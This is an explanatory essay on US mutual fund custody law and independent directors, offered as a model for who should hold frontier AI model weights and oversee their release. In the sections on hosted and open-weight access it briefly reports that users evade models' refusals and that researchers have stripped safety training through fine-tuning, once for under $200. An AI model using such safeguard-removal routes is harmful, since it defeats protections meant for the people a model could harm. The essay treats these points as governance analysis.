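# Mutual fund custodians and independent directors as a model for holding AI model weights

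## How a US mutual fund is organised, and what model weights are

A mutual fund is a pool of investments that many people own together and a hired firm manages. In the United States, the firm that chooses the investments, called the adviser, does not own them. A separate institution, the custodian, normally holds them, and a board of directors that includes people independent of the adviser oversees the adviser's work. The developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, usually both control the stored copies and decide who may use them. Could someone other than the developer hold a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, while independent people decided on its release?

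The first US mutual fund opened in Boston in 1924. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed a series of securities laws, ending with the Investment Company Act of 1940, which still governs how funds organise themselves and keep their assets. US mutual funds held $28.5 trillion at the end of 2024, according to *How US-Registered Investment Companies Operate and the Core Principles Underlying Their Regulation* (2025), a guide from the Investment Company Institute, the industry's trade association. The institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026) reports that mutual funds and related vehicles, such as exchange-traded funds, together owned a third of all US corporate equities at the end of 2025.

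### Following $1,000 through a fund

Suppose an investor puts $1,000 into a stock fund. The fund has $502 million in investments and cash, owes $2 million in unpaid bills, and has 25 million shares held by investors. Subtracting the debts and dividing by the number of shares gives the fund's net asset value, $20 a share. A fund must sell its shares at the first value it calculates after receiving an order, according to *Mutual Funds and Exchange-Traded Funds (ETFs)* (2016), a public guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the 1940 Act. If this fund prices its shares at 4 p.m., an order at 2 p.m. gets that afternoon's $20, and an order at 5 p.m. gets the next business day's price. At $20 a share, the investor receives 50 new shares, leaving sales charges aside. The fund now has $1,000 more and 50 more shares, so each share is still worth $20 and the existing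 investors have neither gained nor lost.

Those 50 shares are a claim on about two millionths of the portfolio. They give the investor no right to pick stocks, and no government agency insures them, so the investor bears the loss if prices fall. The investor can sell the shares back to the fund on any business day, and the fund must pay for them within seven days. If the shares have risen to $21 each when the investor sells, the fund owes $1,050 for all 50.

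The $1,000 goes into the fund's account at the custodian. The fund is a corporation or trust with its own board, but it generally has no employees, according to the Independent Directors Council's *Service Providers*, and outside firms do its work under contract. One of them, the transfer agent, keeps the list of who holds how many shares. Another is the adviser, which usually set up the fund.

The adviser's portfolio manager decides to spend the new money, along with some other cash, on shares in a manufacturer. The adviser places the order with a broker and sends the custodian the details of the trade. On settlement day the custodian pays from the fund's cash account and receives the shares for the fund. No paper certificate has to move, because custodians can hold a fund's securities through a central depository, usually the Depository Trust Company, which records a change of holder as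 a bookkeeping entry. The SEC (2003) requires a custodian that uses a depository to exercise due care by reasonable commercial standards. The custodian checks that the instruction comes from someone authorised to give it, but does not judge whether the manufacturer is a good investment.

The adviser never owned the cash or the shares at any point in this sequence, and in the usual arrangement they never passed through its accounts. The Act permits other forms of custody under conditions, but the Investment Company Institute reports that nearly all funds use a bank as custodian for their domestic securities.

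The board does not decide individual trades. The Act requires at least 40 percent of directors to be independent of the fund's management, and these independent directors watch the adviser on the investors' behalf. The board must approve the appointment of a chief compliance officer, who reports to the independent directors on whether the fund and its main contractors are following securities law. An outside accounting firm audits the fund's annual statements. The SEC can inspect the fund and bring enforcement cases.

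### Who owns the assets and who gives the orders

| Party | What it owns | What it may order |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Shares in the fund | Redemption of their own shares; they also elect directors and vote on material changes to the adviser's contract |
| Fund | The whole portfolio | Anything the law allows, but only through its directors, officers and contractors |
| Adviser | Its own business: offices, staff contracts, brand | Purchases and sales for the portfolio |
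| Custodian | None of the portfolio | Nothing on its own initiative; it moves assets on authorised instructions |
| Board | None of the portfolio | Approval or refusal of the adviser's contract and fee |

An adviser may also buy shares in a fund it manages, and it often supplies the first $100,000 or more to start one. Like any other investor, it then has a claim in proportion to its shares, but it gains no title to the rest of the portfolio.

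John Morley's *The Separation of Funds and Managers* illustrates the practical value of this separation with Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual, which both managed funds and went bankrupt in 2008. Their creditors could claim the companies' own property, including any fund shares the companies held, but not the funds' property. If the investments and the management business had belonged to a single legal entity, every creditor of the business would have had a potential claim on the investments.

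Morley also argues that investors accept so little say over the people managing their money because they can withdraw it. A mutual fund investor who redeems shares takes assets out of the manager's hands and shrinks the manager's fee, whereas a shareholder who sells stock in an ordinary company to somebody else leaves the company with its factories and cash. On this account, the right to redeem gives fund investors much of the power over managers that voting gives shareholders elsewhere. Copying the fund structure for AI would not give that power to people whom a model might harm, because they hold no shares to redeem.

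Advisers run mutual funds even though they don't own the assets. In a brief for *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders*, which SEC lawyers also signed, the Department of Justice quoted a 1977 SEC finding that an adviser "almost always controls the fund". The adviser typically creates the fund, selects its directors and manages its daily affairs. It also recruits the independent directors when the fund is new. The government argued that an adviser with this much control should answer to private plaintiffs for misleading statements in its funds' prospectuses. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2011. It held that only the party ultimately responsible for a disclosure "makes" the statement, as the law firm Blank Rome summarises the ruling, and the fund was a separate legal entity owned entirely by its investors. The legal separation that protects a fund from its adviser's creditors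 can therefore also protect the adviser from liability in some lawsuits.

### What model weights are

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, turns a typed question into numbers, puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are numbers stored in the model and used in those calculations, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that studied the publication of weights in 2024, says the weights are what the model has learned in training and determine its behaviour.

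Training sets the values of the weights, and no programmer chooses them. The weights start close to random. The developer's software gives the model a passage of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of tokens, these shifts produce a model that predicts text well. Later rounds of training, on fewer examples, shape how the model responds to requests and which ones it refuses.

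Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive sold in electronics shops. Running the model also requires software that reproduces its design and enough suitable chips, but not the training data, research staff or months of computing time used to create it.

Weights are a file, so a copy works exactly as well as the original, and the original stays where it was. A depository's books, by contrast, show one holder for each share at a time, so moving a share into one account takes it out of another. A fund can discover that a share is missing by comparing its own records with the custodian's. Copying a weights file leaves nothing missing, and there is no central register that would show the second copy. A custodian of weights could therefore prove that it still had the file,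 but not that nobody else had a copy.

Another difference is that shares can earn dividends for the fund while sitting untouched with a custodian for years, whereas weights do nothing in storage. To run the model, the weights have to be in the memory of the chips doing the calculation, because every token of output depends on them. A large model is spread across several chips, and a popular service runs many copies at once, often in more than one data centre. Whoever holds the weights must therefore either operate those machines or give the weights, in some form, to whoever does.

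### Internal use, hosted access and open-weight release

A developer can use a finished model internally without releasing it. In internal use, the developer's staff run the model on machines the company controls, for example to write software or to do research and help build the next model. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, and an overseer whose authority began only at release would have no say over how it is used internally.

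With hosted access, customers send inputs through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receive the outputs. The weights stay on the provider's servers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that the developer can still monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. None of these controls is fully reliable. Users find phrasings that get around a model's refusals, and researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards through its provider's paid fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on a customer's own examples. But the provider can detect such an attack and close the account.

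In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the files for anyone to download and loses all those powers over each downloaded copy. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could take the files down. Removing safeguards from published weights is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. The NTIA sees some room for legal takedown requests against the largest models, since people tend to run those in commercial data centres. It also points out that having the weights lets users adapt a model to a neglected language, or run it on hospital records without sending the records to anyone.

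There are also options in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages and watching for trouble at each one. Whether a decision can be reversed matters most in settling who should make it. A fund that regrets buying a stock can sell it, perhaps at a loss, and a provider that regrets offering hosted access can switch it off, though it cannot undo what customers have already done. A developer that regrets publishing weights can do very little. Partly for this reason, Toh and Jain would take some of the decision away from developers. They separate how capable a system may become from who may have it, and recommend that an independent evaluation body set the conditions of access.

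### Theft and authorised misuse

The 1940 Act deals with two kinds of harm that need different remedies, and any counterpart for model weights would have to deal with both.

One risk is loss or theft of the asset. For instance, an employee of the adviser might move a fund's money into a private account. Separate custody makes this harder, and the Act also requires funds to carry fidelity bonds, which insure against embezzlement by employees. Similarly, an intruder or a disloyal employee might copy a model's weights, or a recipient might pass them on. The NTIA cites the Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023. Theft from a fund loses its investors money, whereas theft of a model's weights loses the developer a commercial advantage, and the worst damage may fall on strangers if the thief uses the model to attack their computers.

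The other harm comes from people who are entitled to use the asset and use it badly. In the 1920s fund insiders traded securities with their own funds on terms that favoured themselves, and borrowed from the funds. Congress responded with prohibitions on dealings between a fund and its affiliates. The plaintiffs in the Janus case alleged that the adviser had secret arrangements that let several hedge funds trade rapidly in and out of its mutual funds, at the expense of long-term investors, while the prospectuses gave the impression that it was working to curb such trading. Nobody would have needed to break into an account to do this, and a custodian that received proper instructions for each payment would have had no reason to refuse.

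Authorised misuse of a model could mean that a developer offers hosted access despite alarming test results, that its managers use an unreleased model for purposes the public would never accept, or that a paying customer commits fraud through a valid account. Securing the weights against theft prevents none of this, because these people already have permission to use the model. Once the weights are released openly, anyone may have a copy, so the distinction between theft and authorised misuse disappears. A custodian can therefore protect the weights only until someone with the authority to publish them orders their release.

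## The custody rule of 1940

In the 1930s no federal law specified who had to hold the securities of an investment trust, as Americans then called an investment company. The SEC spent four years studying these trusts for Congress and produced, by Time's count, twelve volumes and 6,000 pages. One part described abuses in seven chapters, an SEC witness told the U.S. House of Representatives (1940). During the study, a group of buyers with almost no money of their own took over a trust and emptied it in five months.

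### How Continental Securities lost its portfolio

Continental Securities Corporation, founded in 1924, held investments worth about $3.3 million in October 1937. By March 1938, when a federal judge appointed a bankruptcy trustee, at most $50,000 remained. Alfred Cook, the trustee's lawyer, traced the rest in testimony that appears in the U.S. Senate's *Investment Trusts and Investment Companies* (1940).

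Continental had sold bonds and preferred shares to the public, and these ranked ahead of its common shares. Those claims exceeded the value of everything it owned, leaving each common share with a net asset value of about minus $22. But only the common shares carried votes. The buyers offered $20 a share for 29,000 of the roughly 57,000 common shares, or $580,000 for stock with no net assets behind it. As a condition of payment, the old directors would resign one at a time, and the remaining directors would fill each empty seat with a nominee of the buyers. The other shareholders had no say. Cook described the nominees as out-of-work clerks and brokerage salesmen.

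The buyers did not have $580,000, so a brokerage firm lent it to their lawyer. As collateral, he promised about $2.5 million of securities from Continental's own portfolio, which the buyers did not yet control. On October 25, 1937, the lawyer paid for the shares, the buyers took control of the board, and they sent $2.5 million of Continental's securities to the lender with instructions to sell up to $700,000 of them. The firm sold somewhat more than that, repaid itself from the proceeds, and passed $106,000 to the lawyer to share with his associates. To cover the gap in the books, the new directors had Continental buy $700,000 of preferred stock in Fiscal Management Co., a Canadian company the buyers had set up, which had no real assets.

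The group went on to buy other companies with Continental's money. Cook's figures in the U.S. Senate record account for nearly all of the $3.3 million:

| What Continental's money paid for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Its own controlling shares, with commissions | $700,000 |
| The firm that managed another trust, Administered Fund Second, with commissions | $354,000 |
| Part of the price of control of a third trust, Reynolds Investing | $1,106,000 |
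| Instalments on a utilities company, lost when the purchase collapsed | $447,000 |
| An aircraft company | $150,000 |
| A stock exchange seat for a brokerage clerk, with a fee | $106,000 |
| Trading commissions and support for a fourth trust | about $250,000 |

A state jury acquitted the defendants of stealing the first $700,000, and the judge called the verdict a miscarriage of justice. A federal jury convicted some of the group of mail fraud and conspiracy. The trustee also reached a $1.25 million settlement with the firm that had lent the $580,000 and the firm that had sold the shares.

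Continental's buyers first acquired the right to give orders about its portfolio, then misused that authority to steal the securities. A board that had taken office by the usual procedure ordered the sales. Hugh Fulton, who prosecuted several of these cases, told the senators that this made his work hard. An honest mistake was a defence, so he had to prove that an exchange of good securities for bad ones was deliberate.

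### Would an outside custodian have stopped it?

Fulton called an investment trust "little more than a safe deposit box", because securities worth millions could fit on a few square feet of table. At First Income Trading, the first trust in the series, the managers changed the board and wrapped up the securities that would sell easily. They then took them down in an elevator and handed them to the brokerage firm that was lending the purchase price. If a bank had held those securities, it would at least have had to receive an instruction and release them.

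One episode suggests that an outside custodian could have mattered. Administered Fund Second had a portfolio of about $4 million, deposited with a trust company in Jersey City. The group bought the firm that managed the fund and replaced its directors, just as at Continental. But Cook says in the U.S. Senate record that the group evidently felt unable to do as it liked with the securities and left at least a percentage of them alone. He attributes this both to the trust company holding the securities and to the fund being open-end, meaning that its investors could redeem their shares. He doesn't separate the effects of the two, and he was inferring what the group had thought. Still, this is the closest his testimony comes to comparing a trust that had an outside custodian with one that didn't.

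The looting of Insuranshares Corporation is less encouraging, because the outside institution that handled its most valuable asset made the fraud quicker. That asset was a block of shares in New England Fund, which anyone entitled to them could cash in Boston. According to Fulton's testimony in the U.S. Senate record, the group installed five new directors at a cost of $100 each and had Insuranshares pay $500,000 for preferred stock in a company with assets of less than $3,000. One of the lawyers was to fly the New England Fund shares from Newark to Boston, where the depository arranged to stay open late so that he could cash them the same day.

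Fulton thought the bill then before the Senate would have prevented these frauds, but he did not mention custody. He credited three other provisions, which would have required shareholders to approve a change in fundamental investment policy, stopped directors from handing over a whole board without a shareholder vote, and restricted trades between a trust and its affiliates. Each would have caused delay and publicity, and either would have thwarted the buyers, because they needed to exchange the lender's cheque for the trust's securities within about an hour. He called publicity "the most important feature".

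David Schenker, who ran much of the SEC's investigation, had seen publicity work without any statute. In early 1938 a man told him he was about to sell control of a trust for about $2 million, although his shares had no asset value. The buyer planned to pay him by selling the trust's best stocks. Schenker asked the man why he did not tell his shareholders and wait for the annual meeting, and the sale never took place.

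Congress passed the Investment Company Act in August 1940 with several remedies for looting. The Act made it a federal crime to embezzle an investment company's funds. Until then, as Schenker explained in the U.S. Senate hearings, prosecutors had to bring a mail fraud case. Section 17 restricted dealings between a fund and its affiliates, including sales like that of the Fiscal Management stock. Section 17(f) regulated who could hold the fund's securities, which made it harder for managers to physically take them.

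### Who may hold a fund's assets

Under Section 17(f), a fund may place its securities with a bank that meets the Act's requirements, with a member of a national securities exchange, or in its own custody (Gault-Brown, 2023, *Responding to the SEC Staff on the Custody of Digital Assets*). The second and third options are subject to SEC rules.

Under the Act, many trust companies count as banks, provided that a state or federal authority supervises and examines them. If a fund instead chooses an exchange member, usually a brokerage firm, its board must ratify the custody contract every year and the SEC must receive a copy, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Custody of investments by registered management investment company* (2018).

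The custodian does not have to be independent of the adviser. A bank can sponsor a fund, manage its portfolio through a subsidiary and also hold its securities. In 1999 Congress authorised the SEC to set conditions for bank-sponsored funds that keep their assets with an affiliated bank. The SEC (2003) said the aim was to deal with conflicts of interest and misappropriation, the same problems that arise when a fund holds its own assets. The SEC did not use that authority when it rewrote its rule on depositories in 2003.

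The self-custody rule, rule 17f-2, can also apply when an affiliated bank holds a fund's assets. Gault-Brown explains that a fund counts as holding its own assets if its directors, officers, employees or agents can withdraw them from a bank at will. An adviser acts as the fund's agent, so if the adviser's staff can take securities out of its sister bank whenever they choose, the fund must follow the self-custody rule even though the securities are in the bank's vault. The extra conditions are then the rule's access limits, written records and surprise examinations.

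This matters for AI because a developer could set up a subsidiary, call it a custodian and transfer the weights to it. Under Rule 17f-2, custody would depend on who can get at the asset, whatever the subsidiary is called.

### Self-custody, step by step

Rule 17f-2 requires a fund that has custody of its own share certificates to store them in a bank's vault, or with another company whose operations and premises the government supervises. The certificates must be kept physically apart from anybody else's securities.

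Before anyone can retrieve the fund's securities, its board must pass a resolution naming the people with access. The board may name no more than five, all of them officers or responsible employees. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement Rule 17f-2*, the requirement makes directors consider whether each person is trustworthy.

Two of the people on the list must act together, so nobody can remove the certificate alone. They then sign a note recording the date and time, the security's name, amount and certificate number, the reason for the withdrawal, and who will receive the security. Each note has a serial number, so a gap in the numbers can show that somebody destroyed one. The fund must keep each note for at least a year.

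The two people send the note to another officer or director chosen by the board for the purpose, who can compare it with the sale the fund meant to make. If the note records a delivery to a stranger, or if the adviser never sold any railway shares, this person outside the vault has a reason to ask questions.

An independent accountant examines the securities at least three times in each financial year. The accountant chooses at least two of the dates without telling the fund, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) specifies, and sends the SEC a certificate describing what the examination covered. From 1941 the SEC generally expected accountants to inspect the securities themselves. Surprise matters because two insiders working together could remove a security certificate without writing a note, then return it or borrow a substitute before an inspection they knew was coming.

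The SEC last changed the rule materially in 1947, according to its *Rule 17f-2 Supporting Statement 2018* (2018), and the rule was still in force in June 2026. Few funds rely on it. About 206 a year filed the accountant's certificate in 2015 to 2017, and about 165 a year in 2020 to 2022. The SEC more recently estimated that a typical fund using the rule writes 973 notes a year, each taking a quarter of an hour. Staff and directors' time costs each fund about $84,000 a year, and accountants and outside lawyers cost about another $67,000. These figures are rough, based on conversations with people in the industry rather than a representative survey. The SEC also suggests that self-custody may be simpler or cheaper for small funds than an ordinary bank arrangement, although whether it is cheaper at about $150,000 a year would depend on what the bank charged.

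The rule protects against insiders who take securities without the board's approval. It would have protected much less against the new board at Continental, which could have passed a resolution putting its own people on the access list. Those people could have gone to the vault in pairs, recorded each withdrawal correctly and sent the notes to another of the buyers' nominees. An accountant arriving unannounced would have confirmed that $700,000 of Fiscal Management preferred stock was in the vault as recorded, without checking whether it was worth what the fund paid.

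A developer could require two people to approve any access to model weights and send a log of each access to someone outside the team. The accountant's count would help little against copying.

### From certificates to book entries

Both the Act and rule 17f-2 were written on the assumption that owning a share meant holding a paper certificate. By the end of the 1960s Wall Street could not process the volume of certificates, which became known as the paperwork crisis. In 1970 Congress added a provision letting funds and their custodians transfer securities through book entries at a central depository. The SEC set the conditions in rule 17f-4 in 1978.

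Those conditions were meant to give securities held as book entries the protection a vault had given paper certificates. Gault-Brown lists four. The custodian had to keep its customers' securities in a separate account at the depository, notify the fund of each transfer, and pass on reports about internal accounting controls. The fund's board had to approve the arrangement and review it every year. The custodian also had to earmark securities by marking in its records which ones belonged to which fund.

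By 2003 most investors held securities indirectly, through a chain of accounts. Suppose a custodian serves three funds that own 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 shares in the same company. The depository's books show only that the custodian has 60,000 shares for its customers. Only the custodian's own records show how many belong to each fund. Under the state law that governs these accounts, each fund has a proportional interest in the whole 60,000. If the custodian turned out to have only 54,000, the funds would share the shortage and be entitled to 9,000, 18,000 and 27,000 shares respectively, before any claim against the custodian for the rest.

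No fund in such a chain owns particular certificates that could be set aside for it. In its 2003 amendments the SEC dropped the requirements to segregate, earmark and confirm. A custodian that uses a depository must now instead exercise due care in obtaining and maintaining the securities. It must also give the fund, on request, any available reports on its internal accounting controls and financial strength. A fund that deals directly with a depository must have its own controls to prevent unauthorised instructions.

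The SEC's two main reasons were that experience since 1978 had shown depositories to be much less risky than it had feared, and that the old procedures were expensive. SEC staff estimated that about 130 custodians were spending a total of 66,300 hours and $3.7 million a year on them. Nearly all of that time went on earmarking and daily confirmations, and only about ten hours per custodian went on segregation. The SEC also ended the requirement that directors approve depository arrangements, which it now considered routine.

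A due care standard can adapt to new technology more easily than a list of procedures can. But it works only if the industry has commercial standards that a court or regulator can recognise. Custodians and depositories had 25 years of experience under detailed rules before the SEC replaced those rules with the general standard. Custodians of model weights would have no such history, so an early rule for them would probably need to specify procedures.

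### Loans that no vault can hold

Many funds buy parts of large corporate loans. A bank or other institution acting as administrative agent manages each loan for the lenders and keeps the register of their shares. Most of these loan interests no longer have a certificate, so there is nothing for a fund to put in a vault or for an accountant to inspect.

In January 2021 the SEC's staff responded to the problem with a no-action letter, a statement that it would not recommend enforcement if a fund met certain conditions. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Staff No-Action Letter Permits Funds to Self-Custody Certain Loan Interests*, the letter lets funds hold their own loan interests without complying strictly with rule 17f-2. The agent must record each interest in the name of the fund, not the adviser, and must have no affiliation with either. The fund must regularly check its own records against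 the agent's. Only a few people may send instructions, and they must use passwords or similar security.

The staff also accepted one annual audit in place of the three yearly examinations, provided that an independent accountant confirms the loan interests and reconciles them with the fund's records. Gault-Brown adds that the people who manage the fund's investments or send its instructions cannot do the fund's own reconciliations.

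An earlier letter, to the Gardner Fund in 1988, had used the same approach for a fund that invested in other funds. The transfer agents of those other funds recorded the investing fund's holdings and confirmed each transaction, and the investing fund had to check the confirmations daily against the trades it had authorised.

The arrangement works because ownership of the loans depends on the agent's register, so someone who stole or copied all of a fund's loan papers would not own any part of the loans. The staff could therefore replace the vault with an unaffiliated record-keeper, limits on who may instruct it, and regular comparison of two sets of records. Gault-Brown doubts that the same relief would cover a digital asset controlled by a secret key, because a third party who obtained the key could take the asset.

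The same doubt applies to model weights, since a thief who has copied them needs no entry in a register to run the model.

### What the custody rule has prevented

The 1940 Senate hearings contain no clear figure for the losses from looting and mismanagement that Congress was trying to stop, although a senator asked the SEC's lawyers for one. An analysis in the hearings found that 52 investment companies that had liquidated or gone into receivership had lost more than 86 percent of the capital paid into them. Much of that loss may have come from the fall in share prices after 1929. At Insuranshares, the depression had cut a $15 million portfolio to about $4 million before the first group of looters arrived, and they reduced it to roughly $300,000 in about a year.

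The SEC's published case for keeping rule 17f-2 relies, for the period since 1940, on reasoning about incentives. In its supporting statement, the SEC says that fewer surprise examinations might weaken the deterrent and raise the risk of misappropriation. It estimates the hours and dollars that compliance requires, but does not report how many thefts the rule has prevented or detected, or compare funds that hold their own assets with funds that use a bank.

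A count of thefts would help, but it would not isolate the effect of custody, because the same Act restricted dealings with affiliates, required shareholder votes and made embezzlement a federal crime. Funds also choose their own form of custody, so the few that hold their own assets may differ from the rest in size or type of investment.

Custody probably deserves the most credit for making thefts like the one by the managers of First Income Trading harder. Most funds now leave their securities with a bank, so an employee of the fund manager who wants to steal them has to get a false instruction past the bank's staff. Technology has also helped, because most of those securities no longer exist as paper that anyone could carry away.

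## Independent directors and the adviser's contract

The buyers of Continental Securities could empty it of its assets because they had chosen everyone on its board. The Investment Company Act makes this harder by reserving some board seats for people without ties to a fund's management. It also gives these directors a separate vote, normally every year, on whether to renew the adviser's contract.

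### Who counts as independent

Under the Act, a director with certain ties to the fund or its adviser is an "interested person" and does not count as independent. A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. Harris Associates L.P.* (2010), a decision about advisers' fees, lists the main ties. Interested persons include anyone who holds 5 percent or more of the adviser's voting securities, anyone who controls the adviser, and the adviser's officers, directors, partners and employees. Their immediate families also count, as do the fund's lawyers and some brokers.

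*Mutual Fund Independent Directors* (Phillips, 2003), a paper for the Investment Company Institute, explains that some ties bar a person from serving as an independent director only for two years. A lawyer who has advised the fund must wait that long before serving. The SEC can also declare a director interested because of a material business or professional relationship within the past two years. Owning shares in the fund does not disqualify a director.

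A director can pass this test and still have money at stake in the adviser's success. Victor Morgenstern had been chief executive of a partner in the advisory firm Harris Associates, and after he retired he became a disinterested trustee of Harris's funds. Investors objected that he could lose some of his deferred pay if Harris missed certain revenue targets. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit rejected this objection and found the funds' procedures sound, as it later recounted in *Jerry Jones v. Harris Associates* (2015). A similar list for people overseeing an AI developer would need to cover ties that Congress had no reason to consider in 1940, such as unvested shares in the developer or a stake in a rival laboratory.

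### From 40 percent to a majority

Under section 10(a), which FindLaw reproduces, interested persons may fill no more than 60 percent of a fund's board, so at least 40 percent of directors must be independent. The 1940 version limited only people affiliated with the adviser. In 1970, Congress widened the limit to cover all interested persons.

In practice, the required share of independent directors is usually higher. According to Phillips, most advisers are affiliated with the firm that distributes the fund's shares, and a majority of the board must then be independent of both firms. In January 2001, the SEC also amended ten rules that exempt funds from some of the Act's restrictions on dealings with affiliates, for instance to allow certain mergers between funds with the same adviser. Under the amendments, a fund could rely on any of these rules only if a majority of its directors were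 independent. Nearly every fund uses at least one of them.

A fund that gave up the exemptions and used an unaffiliated distributor could still have a board with only 40 percent independent directors, but few do. According to the Investment Company Institute's *Yes, Your Fund's Board Is Watching Out for You* (2012), independent directors held 75 percent of the seats in more than 90 percent of fund groups. After a trading scandal in 2003, the SEC tried to make 75 percent independent directors a condition of the exemptions.

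### How directors get their seats and their pay

The adviser chooses a new fund's first directors. The Act requires shareholders to elect them and approve the adviser's contract. *Taking Exit Rights Seriously* (Morley and Curtis, 2010) describes how advisers meet this requirement by giving all the initial shares to their own affiliates, which vote before anyone else invests. The directors can then serve indefinitely, because most funds don't have to hold annual meetings.

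When a seat later becomes vacant, the 2001 rules require the existing independent directors to choose any new independent director. Section 16(a) in the U.S. Code allows the board to appoint that person without an election if shareholders have elected at least two-thirds of the directors then in office. A board of nine can so have three appointed members, but a fourth would have to win a shareholder vote. This rule would have stopped the seat-by-seat takeover of Continental's board partway through.

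Independent directors set their own pay, and each fund must disclose it. The amount depends on the number and complexity of the funds they oversee and the time this takes. Unlike directors of ordinary companies, they receive no shares or options in the fund as pay. The Investment Company Institute argues that letting directors set their own pay protects the board's independence, because the adviser can't cut the pay of a director who asks awkward questions. But one board usually oversees many of an adviser's funds, so a director's whole income from this work may depend on a single adviser staying in business.

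### The yearly vote

An adviser may work for a fund only under a written contract that states precisely what it will be paid. The contract can run for up to two years at first. After that, it continues only if the board or the shareholders approve it at least once a year.

Section 15(c) also requires a majority of the independent directors to approve the contract and each renewal, voting in person at a meeting called for that purpose. On a board with six interested directors and four independent ones, renewal needs three of the four independent votes even if all six interested directors favour it, so two independent directors can block it. In an ordinary majority vote, the six interested directors could renew the contract even if all four independent directors objected.

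Before voting, the directors must request the information they reasonably need to evaluate the contract, and the adviser must provide it. According to Phillips, boards usually examine the fund's performance, the quality of the adviser's services, what those services cost the adviser, and how much profit it makes. They also ask whether growth has made the fund cheaper to run per dollar of assets, what other benefits the adviser gets from the relationship, and what similar funds pay.

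Every advisory contract must allow the board, or shareholders by majority vote, to end it at any time without penalty, on no more than 60 days' notice. The full board votes on early termination, so four independent directors on a board of ten could not force it alone. The contract ends automatically if the adviser transfers it to someone else, which includes selling control of the advisory firm. Shareholders must also approve a new adviser's contract.

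Under this system, the adviser's authority lapses unless the independent directors renew it. A board with the same power over a frontier model could let the developer's permission to run the model expire without having to prove misconduct. The duty to provide information would matter just as much, because the developer would have produced most of the evidence about the model's risks.

### Directors as watchdogs

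In November 1969 the mutual fund Fundamental Investors bought $20 million of short-term notes issued by the Penn Central railroad. The notes had the highest credit rating, but Penn Central defaulted the following June. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the fund's board then authorised a suit against Goldman Sachs, the dealer in the notes.

Some shareholders also sued on the fund's behalf, accusing its adviser and several directors of breaching their duties. Five directors who were neither defendants nor affiliated with the adviser had to decide whether that suit should continue. They hired Stanley Fuld, a former chief judge of New York's highest court, who interviewed officers and examined the files. He concluded that neither the adviser nor the directors had broken the law or their contracts, according to the trial court's opinion in *Lasker v. Burks*, which quotes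 him. The five then asked the court to dismiss the suit.

In *Burks v. Lasker* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that independent directors could end a serious suit against their fellow directors if state law gave them the power and its use was consistent with federal policy. This reversed an appeals court ruling that they could never do so. The Court reasoned that Congress had given independent directors the main responsibility for protecting shareholders, and that they might reasonably decide a suit would cost the fund more than it could recover. It called them "independent watchdogs" and thought it paradoxical for Congress to rely on watchdogs and then muzzle them. The directors who are supposed to restrain the adviser can therefore also protect it from the fund's investors, if they conclude in good faith that a suit is not worthwhile.

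### What counts as an excessive fee

Shareholders who think the board has agreed to pay too much can sue the adviser directly under section 36(b). Congress added this right in 1970, partly because advisers kept charging about 0.5 percent of assets a year as their funds grew. At that rate, a fund that grows from $100 million to $1 billion pays its adviser $5 million a year instead of $500,000, although choosing its investments is not ten times as much work.

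The SEC wanted courts to decide whether fees were reasonable. The industry objected that this would lead to government price-setting, and Congress compromised by giving advisers a "fiduciary duty" regarding their pay but did not define the duty. A fiduciary must normally put the client's interests ahead of its own, which is hard to apply to the fiduciary's own fee.

In 1982, a federal appeals court defined when an adviser's fee breaks the law, in *Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch Asset Management*. The fee must be "so disproportionately large that it bears no reasonable relationship to the services rendered" and larger than arm's-length bargaining, between parties with no ties to each other, could have produced. The court considered much the same facts that boards now review each year, along with how independent and careful the directors had been. It was wary of relying on what other funds paid,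 because funds may compete for investors without advisers competing to manage the funds.

*Jones v. Harris Associates* tested this standard. Investors in three Oakmark funds sued their adviser, Harris Associates. Litigation and Trial (2009), a lawyer's blog, gives the yearly fee as 1 percent of the first $2 billion in assets, 0.9 percent of the next $1 billion, 0.8 percent of the next $2 billion and 0.75 percent of anything above $5 billion. At those rates, a $6 billion fund would pay $52.5 million a year, or 0.875 percent of its assets.

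The investors' strongest evidence was that Harris charged its own funds more than twice what it charged independent clients. At that ratio, an independent client with $6 billion would have paid less than about $26 million. A panel of the Seventh Circuit still ruled for Harris in 2008. It held that an adviser had to disclose its fee honestly but faced no cap on the amount, because thousands of funds competed and investors could move their money. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Richard Posner dissented, pointing to the fee gap and questioning whether high fees drove investors away.

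The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the panel's reasoning in 2010 and adopted the Gartenberg test. Investors must prove that a fee lies outside the range that arm's-length bargaining could produce. Courts may compare the fee with those paid by institutional clients such as pension funds, but must allow for differences in the work, since a mutual fund has more investors coming and going, more regulation and higher marketing costs. The justices also warned courts against relying too heavily on fees at other mutual funds, because those may not result from real bargaining either.

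If independent directors have considered the relevant facts, a court should give their decision considerable weight, even if it would have weighed those facts differently. It should examine the fee more closely if the board followed a poor process or the adviser withheld important information. The court is still judging the fee itself, however, and in *Gallus v. Ameriprise Financial* (2012), another appeals court held that a flawed process alone does not violate section 36(b).

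The *Jones* case then went back to the Seventh Circuit, which misfiled the papers and forgot them. In 2015 the court apologised for the delay and ruled for Harris again. The investors had not disputed that Harris's fees were in line with those of comparable funds, or that its funds had done better than average after fees. They had also offered no evidence that Harris did the same work for its pension clients. The court treated fees at other fund groups as evidence of the range that bargaining produces, and so gave much weight to the comparison the Supreme Court had distrusted.

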